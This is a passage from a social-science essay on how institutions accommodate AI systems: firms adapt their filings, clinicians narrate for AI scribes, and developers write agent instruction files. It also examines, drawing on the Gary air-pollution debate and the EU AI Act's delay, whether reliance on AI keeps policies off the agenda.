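The benefits agency and its forms are invented, and the example would matter little if real institutions seldom made such changes. Some writers assume they do. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that once software screens job applications, candidates adjust their CVs, recruiters change their criteria and personnel departments revise their procedures, either to accommodate the tool or to counteract it. This is plausible, but they offer no data on hiring. Studies of companies, job applicants, clinics and software projects now provide some data on these kinds of adjustments.

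For each of these studies, we need to know whether the change came before or after a failure. People may change something because they expect an AI system to fail or to give them a bad result, which is anticipation, or because it already has, which is repair. The benefits team's decision to drop the blank page was anticipation, but removing a comments box after errors had risen would have been repair. Friedrich's account is about anticipation, but a repair resembles the reversals he used as evidence. Repairs are also easier to find, because a failure usually leaves some record.

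### Writing for other people's machines

American public companies file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and software does much of the reading. Automated downloads of these reports rose from about 360,000 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. Some investors use programs that score a report's tone, in the simplest case by counting negative words.

In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked whether companies write their reports differently when machines read them. They estimated each company's machine readership from automated downloads and the share of the company owned by investors equipped with AI. Companies with more machine readers filed reports that were easier for software to process and used fewer words that algorithms score as negative.

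That correlation might exist only because thriving companies attract more machine readers and also have less bad news to report. To address this, Cao and colleagues used the date when the finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing, in 2011. Researchers had often used general dictionaries, which counted words such as "liability" as negative even though they are routine in accounts. Once the list was published, investors' programs could use it, and companies could look up which words to avoid.

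If companies were writing for these programs, words on the new list should have become rarer after 2011, compared with words that only the general dictionaries count as negative. The change should also have been larger at companies with many machine readers. Suppose one such company cut the listed words from 20 to 15 per thousand, while a company with few machine readers went from 20 to 19. The extra drop of four words per thousand would suggest that the first company was writing for machines. Better business there could also explain the drop, but then the other negative words should have become rarer too. Cao and colleagues found the predicted pattern, with companies particularly avoiding the words that algorithms would count against them.

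The published version adds a second event, the 2018 release of BERT, a Google language model that investors could use to judge tone. The effect was stronger at companies that needed to raise outside money and at those with less to fear from lawsuits over what they wrote, as we would expect if managers were weighing the benefits of a cheerful report against the risks.

The design provides good evidence that machine readers caused the change, but weaker evidence about when each company responded. A manager can check a draft against a public list before filing it, which would be anticipation, but some managers may have started doing so only after a program marked down a report and the share price fell. Human analysts could also read the list, so a few companies may have been writing for them.

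Only part of this counts as accommodation. Making a report easier to process helps the software work, but avoiding words it counts as negative while the bad news stays the same makes its scores less accurate. Cao and colleagues mention manipulation as a possible outcome. The companies also rely on investors who use the software, rather than on the software directly. Even so, organisations changed their documents because of how a program would read them, without the programs' owners having to ask.

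The clearest evidence of anticipation concerns individuals. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report 12 studies, with 13,342 people, mostly recruited online, on how applicants present themselves when they expect AI to judge them. In one study, people rated on a seven-point scale how analytically they approach tasks. The average was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. In a field test with 278 applicants for an event-planning job on a freelancing site, applicants described themselves as more analytical when the advertisement said that an AI would assess them (4.41 compared with 4.02), although the site didn't allow proper random assignment.

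These applicants acted on a belief that AI values analysis over intuition, though the AI they were addressing had not turned them down. The belief may be false. Goergen and colleagues then tried to change it by having some people write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong before they applied for places in a research pool. These people presented themselves much as others did to a human assessor, even though only their expectation had changed and not the assessor. The experiment shows that people were acting on a guess about someone's reaction, which Friedrich had to infer from officials' conversations.

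The effect is small, and it doesn't apply directly to institutions, which can more easily test a system and correct a mistaken belief. But the people who write an organisation's grant applications and reports may well share the belief. The study has a clearer implication for institutions that use AI to select people, because they may select different ones. With a cut-off of 6 on the seven-point scale, 27% of participants would have passed only under AI assessment. Some of them would probably have crossed the cut-off anyway, since people don't answer such questions identically twice.

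The US government has openly tried to make data easier for AI systems to use. In January 2025 the Department of Commerce, which includes the Census Bureau, issued guidelines on publishing open data for generative AI, with advice on documentation, formats and licences. The stated aim was to help AI tools find and correctly interpret the department's data. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the world's largest and best "AI-ready" scientific datasets and gave competition with other countries as a reason.

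The Commerce guidelines are partly a repair and partly an anticipation, because chatbots were already getting official figures wrong and officials expected many more people to use chatbots. The guidelines set out what agencies are supposed to do, but we would need to look at the datasets to see how many have changed. Some of this work would be worth doing even if nobody used AI, since a clear label on a column of figures also helps a student with a spreadsheet. The policy is also a poor example of the silent adjustment that interested Friedrich, because officials debated and published it.

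### Speaking aloud for the note-taker

Companies and statistical agencies mostly adapt to AI systems that other people use, while clinics adapt to systems they use themselves. In an early case from Thailand, Google tested a system that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google reported in 2020 on its use in 11 clinics. Its designers had it reject images that were too poor to read, because a guess could be dangerous, and it rejected 21% of the first 1,838. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, so nurses spent time retaking photographs.

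A patient whose image failed was supposed to see a specialist, who might be a long journey away. The researchers later had a specialist look at the rejected images first. That change and the repeated photographs were both repairs. Some nurses also anticipated that patients would make a needless trip, and discouraged them from joining the study. Their anticipation reduced use of the system, whereas the benefits team's anticipation kept its system going.

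More recent evidence concerns AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports interviews with clinicians about why they correct the drafts. A scribe that works from sound misses anything the patient only points to, so ten clinicians said they name the place aloud, for example by saying that there seems to be a rash on the right arm. One narrated each step of an examination as it happened, and others recited standard descriptions of what they found.

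They did this to spend less time editing, so the habit probably began as repair. A doctor who has had to type "right arm" into several drafts learns to say it during the visit. She is then anticipating the omission, because she speaks before the software leaves anything out. A trainee who learns the habit from her may never see the failure that started it. Repair can therefore develop into anticipation, and a researcher who studies the habit late may find only anticipation.

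Individual habits can become an institution's practice. In *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, a single-site study, the doctors who used the scribe most had adapted their note templates to its output, often combining its text with their own. Others refused to change how they worked, or didn't seem to know that they could. The researchers suggested spreading the successful users' methods, such as stating a patient's medical history aloud. If the hospital trained everyone to do this, the institution itself would be accommodating the tool, not just individual doctors.

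Another suggested method was to pause the scribe during the physical examination. A doctor who does this gives up some of the tool's help to examine patients as before. The study can't show whether flexible doctors were more likely to keep using the scribe or whether using it made them flexible. If flexibility came first, the doctors who wouldn't adapt may have stopped using the tool, and a study of heavy users would then overstate how common it is for doctors to adapt.

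Talking for the scribe also affects the patient. MDLinx's *AI scribes promised to reduce EHR burden* points out that doctors may now say aloud what they would once have only written in the note, and that this can be difficult when a patient is frightened. Other patients may be glad to hear what the doctor has found. The interviews show that some clinicians have changed how they talk, and why, but not how many have or how much a typical consultation has changed.

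### Instructions for coding agents

Software projects provide far more data because they keep dated records of almost every change. Many projects now use coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software with limited supervision. An agent may start each task without information about the project's conventions, so developers write instructions in a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads when it starts work.

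Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and active projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, in October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had a file of instructions for coding agents, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. A typical project's instructions were 818 words long, and 82% of projects with instructions had edited them since creating them. About half of these projects required the agent to verify its work before declaring it finished. The census covers only public projects with at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, so it may not describe the private code that most companies work on.

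The files show that accommodation is common but mild. Most of the rules are instructions to follow the project's own conventions, so the project does extra work to write them but doesn't change those conventions. The benefits agency would be in a similar position if it could give its form reader a page of instructions and let claimants write whatever they liked.

A project can also change the code itself to suit an agent. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) compares how AI models restructured well-kept and badly kept code, with quality scored by a measure designed around human readers. Medium-sized models broke the well-kept code less often. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showed no significant difference, which suggests that some agents depend less on well-kept code. Because tidier code can help both people and agents, when a team tidies its code before bringing in an agent,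 we can't tell from the code whether it did so for the agent or for its own programmers.

Projects also probably don't write these files unprompted. The companies that sell coding agents recommend the files, and several agents have a command that drafts one. Zarzycki found signs of such a command in 15.8% of the projects with instructions. In another 93 projects, a programming tool had inserted its own block of text into the file. None of this involves a threat, but a developer who accepts a draft from the provider's software is following a suggestion rather than guessing what the system needs.

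Readers can seldom tell from the files whether a rule was written to prevent an expected problem or to fix one that had already occurred. Zarzycki found that 74% of the instructions give no reason, and only 10.8% of projects mention an incident or other evidence anywhere in their rules. An AI model classified the statements, and it agreed only moderately with his own judgement about their topics. Small differences in his figures therefore don't mean much, but the general lack of explanations seems clear enough.

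A survey of developers suggests, by contrast, that they often write and change rules to correct the AI's mistakes. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 99 developers who had written rules for AI coding tools and let them choose several answers. About 72% had an AI draft the rules and then refined them, 48% added rules when the AI made a mistake, and 35% wrote rules from scratch to fit the project's needs. Asked why they changed existing rules, 78% said they did so to correct the AI's errors.

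But Cai and colleagues also examined 511 recorded changes to rules in public projects, and classed only 6.3% as corrections of AI errors. More than half extended the AI's work to new areas or gave it more background about the project. These figures conflict less with the survey than they seem to, because the survey result is a share of developers rather than of changes. If every developer made one correction and fifteen other changes, all of them could report making corrections, yet corrections would be only 6% of the total. The survey respondents may also have worked on different projects, and developers don't always record that a mistake prompted a change.

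Together, the two sources suggest that developers often make repairs, but that most of the new text they write is background, meant to prevent errors or simply to describe the project. That would make anticipation the larger part of the work. I would not put much weight on this, though, because a developer who writes "the tests are in this folder" may be trying to prevent a mistake or may have just seen the agent look in the wrong folder.

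### Whether the instructions help

Writing instruction files for agents would be an ordinary investment if the files made agents much better at their work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents with and without such files, on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written their own and 300 tasks from a standard benchmark. Automated tests checked the results. The success rate was slightly lower with AI-written files and 2.4 percentage points higher on average with developers' own files, but both differences could easily be chance. The AI-written files made the work 20 to 23% more expensive.

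The agents did act on the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which helps explain the extra cost. The instructions changed how the agents worked without making them noticeably more successful. That may still satisfy a project that wants everyone to use uv, since testing whether a program runs doesn't measure whether the work follows the project's rules.

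Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found that OpenAI's Codex agent worked faster with these files. Across 124 small changes it attempted in 10 projects, its median time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds when the file was present. They didn't fully test whether the results were correct, but they checked 50 tasks to make sure the agent had made a serious attempt. They also chose projects whose files described the structure and conventions of the code, so these files may have been better than average.

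In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran two agents on up to 17 tasks from three projects, for a total of 288 evaluated runs. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without instructions and 56% with the full context file, while Codex passed 59% without and 57% with it. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents had usually made an engineering mistake that no fact in the file would have prevented. The sample is small, and Khatri calculates that a study of this size would detect a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time.

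One of Khatri's projects may help explain the mixed results on speed. Its file included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and it finished sooner. A file may be useful when it contains a fact that takes a long time to discover, and wasteful when it describes what the agent could see for itself. This evidence comes from five tasks, but it fits the advice of Gloaguen and colleagues to include only what the project's other documents leave out.

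The evidence so far suggests that many projects write more instructions than their agents need. Developers may be anticipating failures that wouldn't happen, much as applicants emphasize their analytical traits for an AI that may not favor them. All three experiments used models that newer ones have since surpassed, so results may differ with current models.

In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) examined whether rules remain necessary. He kept his job applications, language study and paperwork in a collection of files that three AI tools edited daily. Whenever an agent made a mistake that might recur, his policy was to add a written rule or an automatic check. Over about six weeks he recorded 118 failures, of which 23 led to a new or edited rule and 38 to a change in code. He corrected the other 57 directly.

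He then chose five old failures and recreated the files as they had been just before each fix. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, attempted each original task three times with the fix and three times without it. It completed four of the five tasks. In three of those, the old mistake didn't happen even without the fix. In the fourth, the model failed to update some totals in the documentation whenever the automatic check was missing.

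The study covered one person's system with very few runs, so we can't use it to estimate what share of rules are obsolete. It also doesn't prove that better models made the fixes unnecessary, because some of the original mistakes may have been flukes. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also tried a rule about time estimates on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which still overestimated, so that rule may never have worked. But the study gives a real example of working around a weakness that a system no longer has, which the benefits agency might also do.

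### How hard the changes are to undo

Unneeded rules would matter less if people regularly removed them. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) followed 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 projects. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its recorded life. The longer an instruction had been in a file, the less likely anyone was to delete it.

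Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they added an instruction and then don't dare to remove it. Testing whether an instruction is still needed is hard because two instructions may prevent the same mistake. Deleting either one does no harm, so each looks unnecessary, but deleting both brings the mistake back. To be certain, a developer would have to test every combination of instructions, and the number of combinations doubles with each added instruction. The median file has 39 instructions, or about 550 billion combinations. Few developers need that much certainty, but they can see that deleting a line carries a risk, while leaving it there does little harm on any given day.

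Some of the evidence supports this account. Developers deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, presumably because they were more likely to remember the reasons for them. Chakrabarti also ran an experiment in which AI models maintained lists of instructions for artificial writing tasks. After 51 rounds, the lists were about 211% longer than necessary, but only 1.4% longer when the models could attach a note explaining each instruction. The lists with notes worked equally well. In real projects, he found the original reasoning recorded for just 0.9% of instructions. Zarzycki's figures imply that about a quarter give some reason, but a general justification is easier to supply than an account of what went wrong.

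However, developers sometimes delete most of a file at once. About two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared did so in rewrites that removed at least three-quarters of a file. In the 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through a first rewrite, the median file lost 73% of its instructions and then began to grow again, faster than before. So these accommodations are not permanent. Somebody can undo most of them in an afternoon, and can restore the old version from the project's records if the result is bad.

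Text is unusually easy to restore, but a hospital whose doctors have stopped writing their own notes can't recover that skill from an archive. None of these studies measures how hard it would be to go back in such a case. Chakrabarti comes closest, but he measures how often people delete instructions, not the hours, errors or lost skill that follow. A hospital could learn more by having some doctors work without the scribe for a month and recording how long their notes took, what the notes left out, and whether the doctors still recited their findings aloud.

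The studies also provide little evidence about institutions that replaced a system or gave it up, because researchers interviewed clinicians who had scribes and examined projects that had instruction files. Most projects in Zarzycki's census had no such file, but these include some that never used an agent, some whose agents worked without instructions, and perhaps some that tried an agent and abandoned it. We can say that many institutions adapt, but we can't say whether they do so more often than they abandon a system until someone follows a group of them from the day they start using one.

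## Whether reliance on AI keeps policies off the agenda

It is hard to tell whether reliance on AI produces non-decisions, in which a demand fails before it reaches the people who could act on it. An institution that drops a policy before anyone decides on it may leave no trace, whereas developers who write instructions for a coding agent leave a dated file. For example, a claim form without a blank page looks the same whether a team gave up on the page last year or nobody ever thought of it. Political scientists had the same difficulty in the 1960s and 1970s when they tried to explain what American cities had failed to do, most famously about smoke.

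### How to study something that did not happen

Nelson Polsby, who defended Dahl's way of studying decisions, pointed out in 1963 that for every event that takes place, countless others do not. The benefits agency didn't add a blank page, print its forms on green paper, or open on Sundays, and somebody has to choose which of these absences to explain. Polsby would accept explaining the absence of outcomes that a significant number of people in the community had wanted and failed to get. He objected to letting outside researchers choose, because they would choose whatever they themselves thought important.

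Lukes quotes this argument in *Power: A Radical View* and replies that we can't conclude that nobody exercised power just because the exercise of power would be hard to prove. He also thinks researchers can often find evidence. They need grounds for a counterfactual, a claim about what people would otherwise have done, and they need to identify what stopped those people from doing it. In an open conflict the counterfactual is easy to support, because the losing side has said what it wanted. The benefits team's draft plan would provide similar evidence if anybody had kept it.

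### Clean air in Gary and East Chicago

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes describes in detail, Matthew Crenson investigated why many American cities took so long to make dirty air a political issue. He first showed that differences in pollution levels and social make-up could not fully explain the delay. He then compared Gary and East Chicago, two neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago passed a pollution-control ordinance in 1949, but Gary did not act until 1962.

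East Chicago had several steel companies and, when it passed its ordinance, no strong party organisation. Gary had a strong party and one dominant employer, U.S. Steel, which had built the city and brought it prosperity. Crenson argued that the company's "mere reputation for power, unsupported by acts of power" was enough to keep the issue from emerging for years. When it did emerge, largely because the state or federal government might step in, U.S. Steel influenced the content of the ordinance without taking any action on it.

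One of Gary's campaigners remembered that the company's executives would nod, agree that the pollution was terrible, and never commit themselves either way. "If only there had been a fight, then something might have been accomplished!" he said. His account is good evidence that the company's silence frustrated people who wanted clean air, but weaker evidence that the company did nothing, because politely agreeing with campaigners may have been a tactic. He had also already raised the issue, whereas Crenson's boldest claim is about people who never did.

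Crenson then used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities to test whether the pattern held elsewhere. Air pollution tended to get less attention as an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and also where industry kept quiet about it. Strong parties usually held the issue back too, because clean air benefits everyone a little and gives a party few favours to hand out. But where industry had a great reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances, because the party could use it to bargain for industry's support. Gary had both a strong party and an industry with such a reputation, so on this result its party should have helped the issue, and U.S. Steel or chance would have to account for more of the delay.

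Crenson also found that people tended to neglect dirty air in cities where industrial development was a local concern, which suggests a more ordinary explanation. Residents of a city that depends on one steelworks may put up with soot to keep their jobs, whatever reaction they expect from the company. Lukes finds it more than plausible that people in Gary would have chosen not to be poisoned, as long as it did not mean losing their jobs. If many residents thought they would lose them, they were weighing one loss against another, as the benefits team did.

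### Dowding's rival explanation

Keith Dowding, who attributes much of what business gets to systematic luck, thinks instead that clean air stayed off Gary's agenda because the residents faced a collective action problem. Suppose that a steel town has 40,000 households, that cleaner air would be worth $500 to each, and that a year of campaigning would cost each household $50 in time and fares. Together they would spend $2 million to gain $20 million. But if one household has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the result, it can expect to gain 50 cents by spending $50, so it stays at home and hopes that others will campaign. A single steel company does not face this problem when it pursues its own interests.

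Dowding, Dunleavy and colleagues argue in *Rational choice and community power structures* that both sides of the debate about power in American towns misread it because they ignored this problem. Their criticism has some merit, since U.S. Steel's silence would have looked the same if the company had never frightened anyone.

However, East Chicago's residents faced the same problem and got their ordinance thirteen years before Gary's did. Dowding attributes the difference to the people who happened to be there. East Chicago had an unusual official in the public attorney's office, who could have earned more in the private sector. Gary eventually had a persistent campaigner with a respiratory disease and therefore a private interest in clean air. Dowding counts this as luck, but not systematic luck, because nobody could have predicted it from the kind of society the two cities belonged to.

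Two cities can't settle the matter, because they differ in many ways and one determined campaigner could easily account for a thirteen-year difference. The wider survey is more useful. If such campaigners turn up at random, they should be no rarer in cities where industry has a reputation for power, yet the issue did worse in those cities. This is evidence against luck as the whole explanation, but causation could run the other way. A campaigner who beats the local steelworks also damages its reputation, so industry may look weak to a later interviewer because the issue flourished.

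The two explanations are also compatible. A household that expects the town's main employer to resent a campaign has one more reason to leave the campaigning to others. Lukes and Haglund argued that employers help make it hard for workers to organise, and a dominant employer may do the same to residents. It seems unwise to treat residents' difficulty in organising as unrelated to the company that built their city.

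### Wolfinger, Debnam and the replies

Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, published in the same year as Crenson's book, complained that nobody, not even the people who introduced the idea of non-decisions, had done empirical research explicitly on them. He blamed the idea itself, which he thought rested on unrealistic assumptions about political life and required data that researchers could hardly ever obtain. He also thought that the data they could obtain would support no sensible conclusion about who had power. Suppose a researcher's theory is that people will demand clean air if left to themselves, and they don't demand it. Either somebody's power stopped them or the theory is wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which. Crenson's comparison is a partial answer, because people in a very similar city did demand clean air.

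Wolfinger was more persuasive in objecting that the term "non-decision" had become too broad. In a 1970 book, Bachrach and Baratz defined a non-decision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger remarked that this seemed to make every victory a non-decision. Bachrach and Baratz even counted a Baltimore business association's warm support for racial integration, because it helped to keep middle-class and militant black residents divided. If both supporting and obstructing a cause can be non-decisions, it is hard to imagine what evidence could show that one had not occurred. A critic could likewise describe a city's decision to buy an AI system as submission to the technology, and its decision to regulate one as a way of making the technology acceptable.

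He also collected cases in which anticipation worked against the people who were supposed to be in charge. In Springdale, the small town where school administrators kept their grievances to themselves, the village board gave way to popular proposals because its members feared a rival slate of candidates. In Seattle, a researcher asked residents to name the most influential people, and they named big businessmen. Most of these businessmen favoured a proposed law to limit the power of unions but were afraid to say so in public, and the proposal failed. This doesn't refute Crenson, who claimed only that a reputation for power discourages others from raising an issue, but it shows that people with such a reputation may be anticipating reactions too.

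Wolfinger and his opponents disagreed about whether to ask the people involved. Bachrach and Baratz thought direct questions would be of little use, since those who suppress an issue may be unaware of doing so or want to hide it, and those who lose may be preoccupied with their defeat. Wolfinger, who had spent time with Mayor Lee of New Haven and his closest aides, reported seeing Lee worry constantly about the next election. Wolfinger seems to have been right on this point, but his evidence helps his opponents more than he may have wished, because it shows that someone close to officials can observe them anticipating a reaction, even if outsiders can't.

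Debnam argued in *Nondecisions and Power* that researchers can study nondecisions with the ordinary methods for studying decisions. He accepted that they may ask why a community failed to do something, and said that the answer concerns power if the inaction was intentional. He admired Crenson's ingenuity but complained that the 51 cities had become "little more than statistical artifacts". That description is fair, but without the survey Crenson would have had only a story about two steel towns, which Dowding's account of the official in the attorney's office would explain just as well.

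In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, Bachrach and Baratz (1975) accused Debnam of contradicting himself by holding both that students of decisions could observe such acts and that the acts were non-events, which nobody can observe. More broadly, they replied that he had missed the purpose of the concept. They believed that in a fairly stable society, the people who shape or reinforce its norms, institutions and procedures have the most power, more than those who make decisions or set agendas. A researcher who studies only decisions takes those norms and procedures for granted.

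That may be true, but it makes their claim harder to test. They also suspected that their own definition of people's interests, as what people say or feel they want, was too narrow for analysing a place where nobody seems to disagree. That problem would arise in an agency where everyone has come to like tick boxes.

### What officials expected

*Structural power in comparative political economy*, by the political scientist Tasha Fairfield (2015), offers a more manageable method for a narrower subject, the structural power that business gets from its investment decisions. Researchers ask whether officials expected a reform to make firms invest less, and whether they changed or abandoned the reform for that reason. If the answer to either question is no, structural power was weak or irrelevant in that case, however much capital the firms owned. Fairfield illustrates the method with Chile's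 2014 tax reform proposal.

In her post for Duck of Minerva, Fairfield points out that lobbying and media campaigns can increase officials' worries about investment or create new ones, so it matters when officials formed an expectation. A finance ministry that predicted a fall in investment before any company had spoken to it was anticipating a reaction, but if the prediction first appears a week after a meeting with the employers' federation, the federation may have prompted it. Fairfield expects business to get its way more consistently when it has both structural power and instrumental power, the kind that comes from political engagement. She adds that elections, and especially popular mobilisation, can counteract them.

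Open pressure can be very hard to distinguish from influence through reputation alone. Indiana History Blog's *The Politics of Pollution in “The Region”* (2018) cites a 1969 account by Carl Weigand, a pollution control official in the same industrial region as Gary. He said that to avoid enforcement, a company sometimes had only to phone a councilman or city hall and mention that "we could move this operation". Such a call is open pressure, though quiet and brief. It would leave no record for a researcher to find, which casts some doubt on the claim that U.S. Steel got what it wanted through reputation alone.

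### A checklist for cases involving AI

These arguments suggest four things to look for before we conclude that reliance on an AI system kept a policy off an institution's agenda.

1. **A live demand.** Somebody wanted the policy at the time, and there is evidence of this other than a researcher's opinion that they should have.
2. **A comparable institution with less reliance.** A similar body that could more easily manage without the system took up the policy, or took it up sooner.
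3. **Evidence of officials' expectations.** Officials expected the policy to make the system fail, work worse or become unavailable, and held back because of it.
4. **A rival explanation excluded.** Cost, poor organisation among supporters, open lobbying or a flaw in the policy would not have produced the same result.

Gary meets the first two conditions well, because its campaigners wanted an ordinance and East Chicago had one. It meets the third only in part, because leaders' views of industry's reputation don't quite show that they kept quiet out of fear of industry. Whether it meets the fourth is still disputed after fifty years. A case about AI that met the conditions only as well as Gary does would still be valuable.

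The fourth condition can also be too strict. Lukes describes cases in which two causes are each enough to produce a result, so removing only one would change nothing. Suppose the benefits agency had no money to print longer forms, and its system couldn't have read them anyway. Reliance on the system would have been enough to keep the blank page off the form, but the lack of money would have kept it off too. A researcher should report both causes.

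A case that fails the checklist is unproven, but reliance may still have kept a policy off the agenda. The first condition excludes institutions whose staff have stopped wanting the policy, and reliance may have changed these institutions the most. But relaxing that condition would admit Polsby's green paper and Sunday opening, so it seems better to miss some real cases than to count imaginary ones.

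Reliance on a system also has to be separated from two other reasons for dropping a policy that affects AI companies.

| Why officials hold back | Invented example | Evidence that would point to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They fear losing a system they use | A hospital drops an audit because doctors would have to work without their AI scribe for two weeks | Internal papers about backlogs, staffing and who could still do the work by hand |
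| They fear losing investment | A region drops a tax on data centres because it expects companies to build elsewhere | Forecasts of jobs and revenue that officials made before companies contacted them |
| Companies lobby them openly | A ministry shortens a list of banned uses after meeting the firms that sell them | Letters, minutes, and drafts that change after the meetings |

Only the hospital example requires reliance on AI. The region's officials would still have reason to worry about the data centres even if the region used no AI systems. A critic who finds that a government has been lenient with AI companies can therefore conclude little about reliance until one of these explanations fits better than the others.

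### The European Union's Digital Omnibus

In 2026, the European Union delayed parts of its AI Act, the year's most prominent retreat from AI rules. The act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or decisions about public benefits. Many of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, explains that the Council and the Parliament adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 29 May 2026. Duties for high-risk uses that the act itself lists now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Duties for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate start on 2 August 2028.

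The amendment has entered into force, according to *Nova pravila za umetno inteligenco*, a report by the Slovenian news site Siol. The report described the amendment's purpose as changing some deadlines and reducing administrative burdens. The rest of the act went ahead, and a new set of duties began on 2 August 2026, as El Español's *El AI Act entra en una nueva fase* (2026) reported that day. The amendment also added some prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December.

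The checklist gives little support for reading the delay as an institution protecting technology it can no longer do without. There was a live demand, since the duties were already in a published law, but that also means they had long since reached the agenda. EU lawmakers debated the delay and adopted it in public, so it was a decision, whatever its motives. A non-decision here would have to be something that never reached the proposal, such as a stricter rule that officials sketched and set aside.

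There is no obvious comparison either, because the new dates apply across the whole Union. A researcher could still check whether national governments that already ran many high-risk systems in their own offices pressed for a longer delay than the others. Such a pattern would be interesting even if it didn't show their reasons.

The public reasons for the delay concern unfinished preparations for the act. The omnibus gives late harmonised standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, and the European Parliament briefing also mentions the slow establishment of national authorities to enforce the act. Harmonised standards are detailed technical rules that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and following them is the easiest way for companies to show that a high-risk system complies with the act. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, with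 a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published one relevant standard, on providers' quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. On the original timetable, companies would have had to meet the high-risk duties in August 2026 without any of the standards.

This explanation would be enough to account for a postponement, but it doesn't exclude others. Officials may have been glad of a respectable reason to do what they already wanted. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, observes that the language around the omnibus was about simplification, reducing burdens and protecting Europe's competitiveness. The talk of competitiveness suggests that officials feared losing investment. To check this using Fairfield's method, we would need to know whether they expected companies to invest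 less if the duties began on time, when they started to expect it, and whether companies had asked for a delay first.

Raposo thinks that the act's requirements for high-risk systems are too heavy and that the omnibus changed little of substance, mainly giving the EU more time. If that is right, it is weak evidence against the investment explanation. Officials who feared that heavy duties would drive companies away would have had reason to lighten the duties as well as postpone them, while officials waiting for standards mostly needed time. But a government may also postpone a rule because it can't agree on how to weaken it.

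One part of the amended timetable does favour systems already in use. Some providers of systems that generate content had until 2 December 2026 to meet one of the transparency duties if their systems were on the market before 2 August, while newer systems got no extension. A regulator worried about interrupting services might write such a rule, but so might one that thought it reasonable to allow more time for altering an old product than for designing a new one. Building codes often treat old and new houses differently too, so the extension doesn't by itself show that existing AI systems had influence over the regulator.

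The omnibus is therefore not evidence that reliance on AI keeps policies off the agenda. Friedrich's inference from reversals also does not apply well to it, because standards bodies, companies and national governments may all have contributed to it.

A second delay would be more revealing. By December 2027, more institutions will probably depend on systems that the act classes as high-risk. Suppose the standards are ready by then, but officials still propose postponing the duties because schools, hospitals and benefits offices could not cope if they had to withdraw their software. That would be evidence that officials were responding to the disruption they expected, and the best rival explanation, that the standards were not ready, would no longer apply. The decision would still be made openly, but it would give us good reason to look for less visible ones inside the same institutions.

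### Other cases, and what would count

None of the other AI cases described so far passes the checklist. The studies of coding agents and AI scribes don't identify any policy that someone wanted and then shelved, and the fights over GPT-4o, Uber and Google were all public. The claim that reliance on AI keeps policies off the agenda is plausible, and the benefits agency illustrates how it could happen, but no real case here establishes it.

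The US government shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026, so officials don't always spare a system that people use. This counts against the strongest version of the claim. Both models later returned. If officials relented because institutions could not manage without the models, that would be the kind of reversal Friedrich looked for, but we can't tell from the return alone why it happened.

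A better test would start with a demand that reaches many institutions at once. For example, a patients' association might write to forty hospitals in the same month, asking each to have outsiders check a sample of AI-drafted notes every quarter and to switch off the scribe during the check. Suppose doctors at twenty of the hospitals still write some notes themselves, while hardly anyone at the other twenty has done so for years. Researchers could count how many boards in each group ever see the proposal, and read the internal emails about it at hospitals where it never reaches the board. They could also ask an independent accountant what the checks would cost at each hospital.

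If the proposal was shelved more often in the hospitals that relied most on the scribe, and the emails were about who would write the notes in the meantime, the case would be stronger than Gary on every point. If it was shelved equally often in both groups, or the emails were mostly about the accountant's estimate, reliance probably had little to do with it. The researchers would need to match the hospitals by size and budget, because a shortage of money could lead a hospital both to rely heavily on a scribe and to shelve the checks.

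Interruptions in AI use can also provide evidence of whether reliance keeps policies off the agenda. Lukes suggests watching what people do in "abnormal times", when whatever normally holds them back is weaker, and mentions how Czechs reacted when political controls relaxed in 1968. Institutions go through a milder version of this when a contract runs out or a provider retires a model. If a hospital's staff propose many audits and new forms in the months when they have no AI scribe to protect, and stop when the next one arrives, they had probably been holding those proposals back. They might also have more to complain about while typing their own notes, so it would matter whether they had drafted the proposals before the interruption.

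## Whether accommodation amounts to leverage

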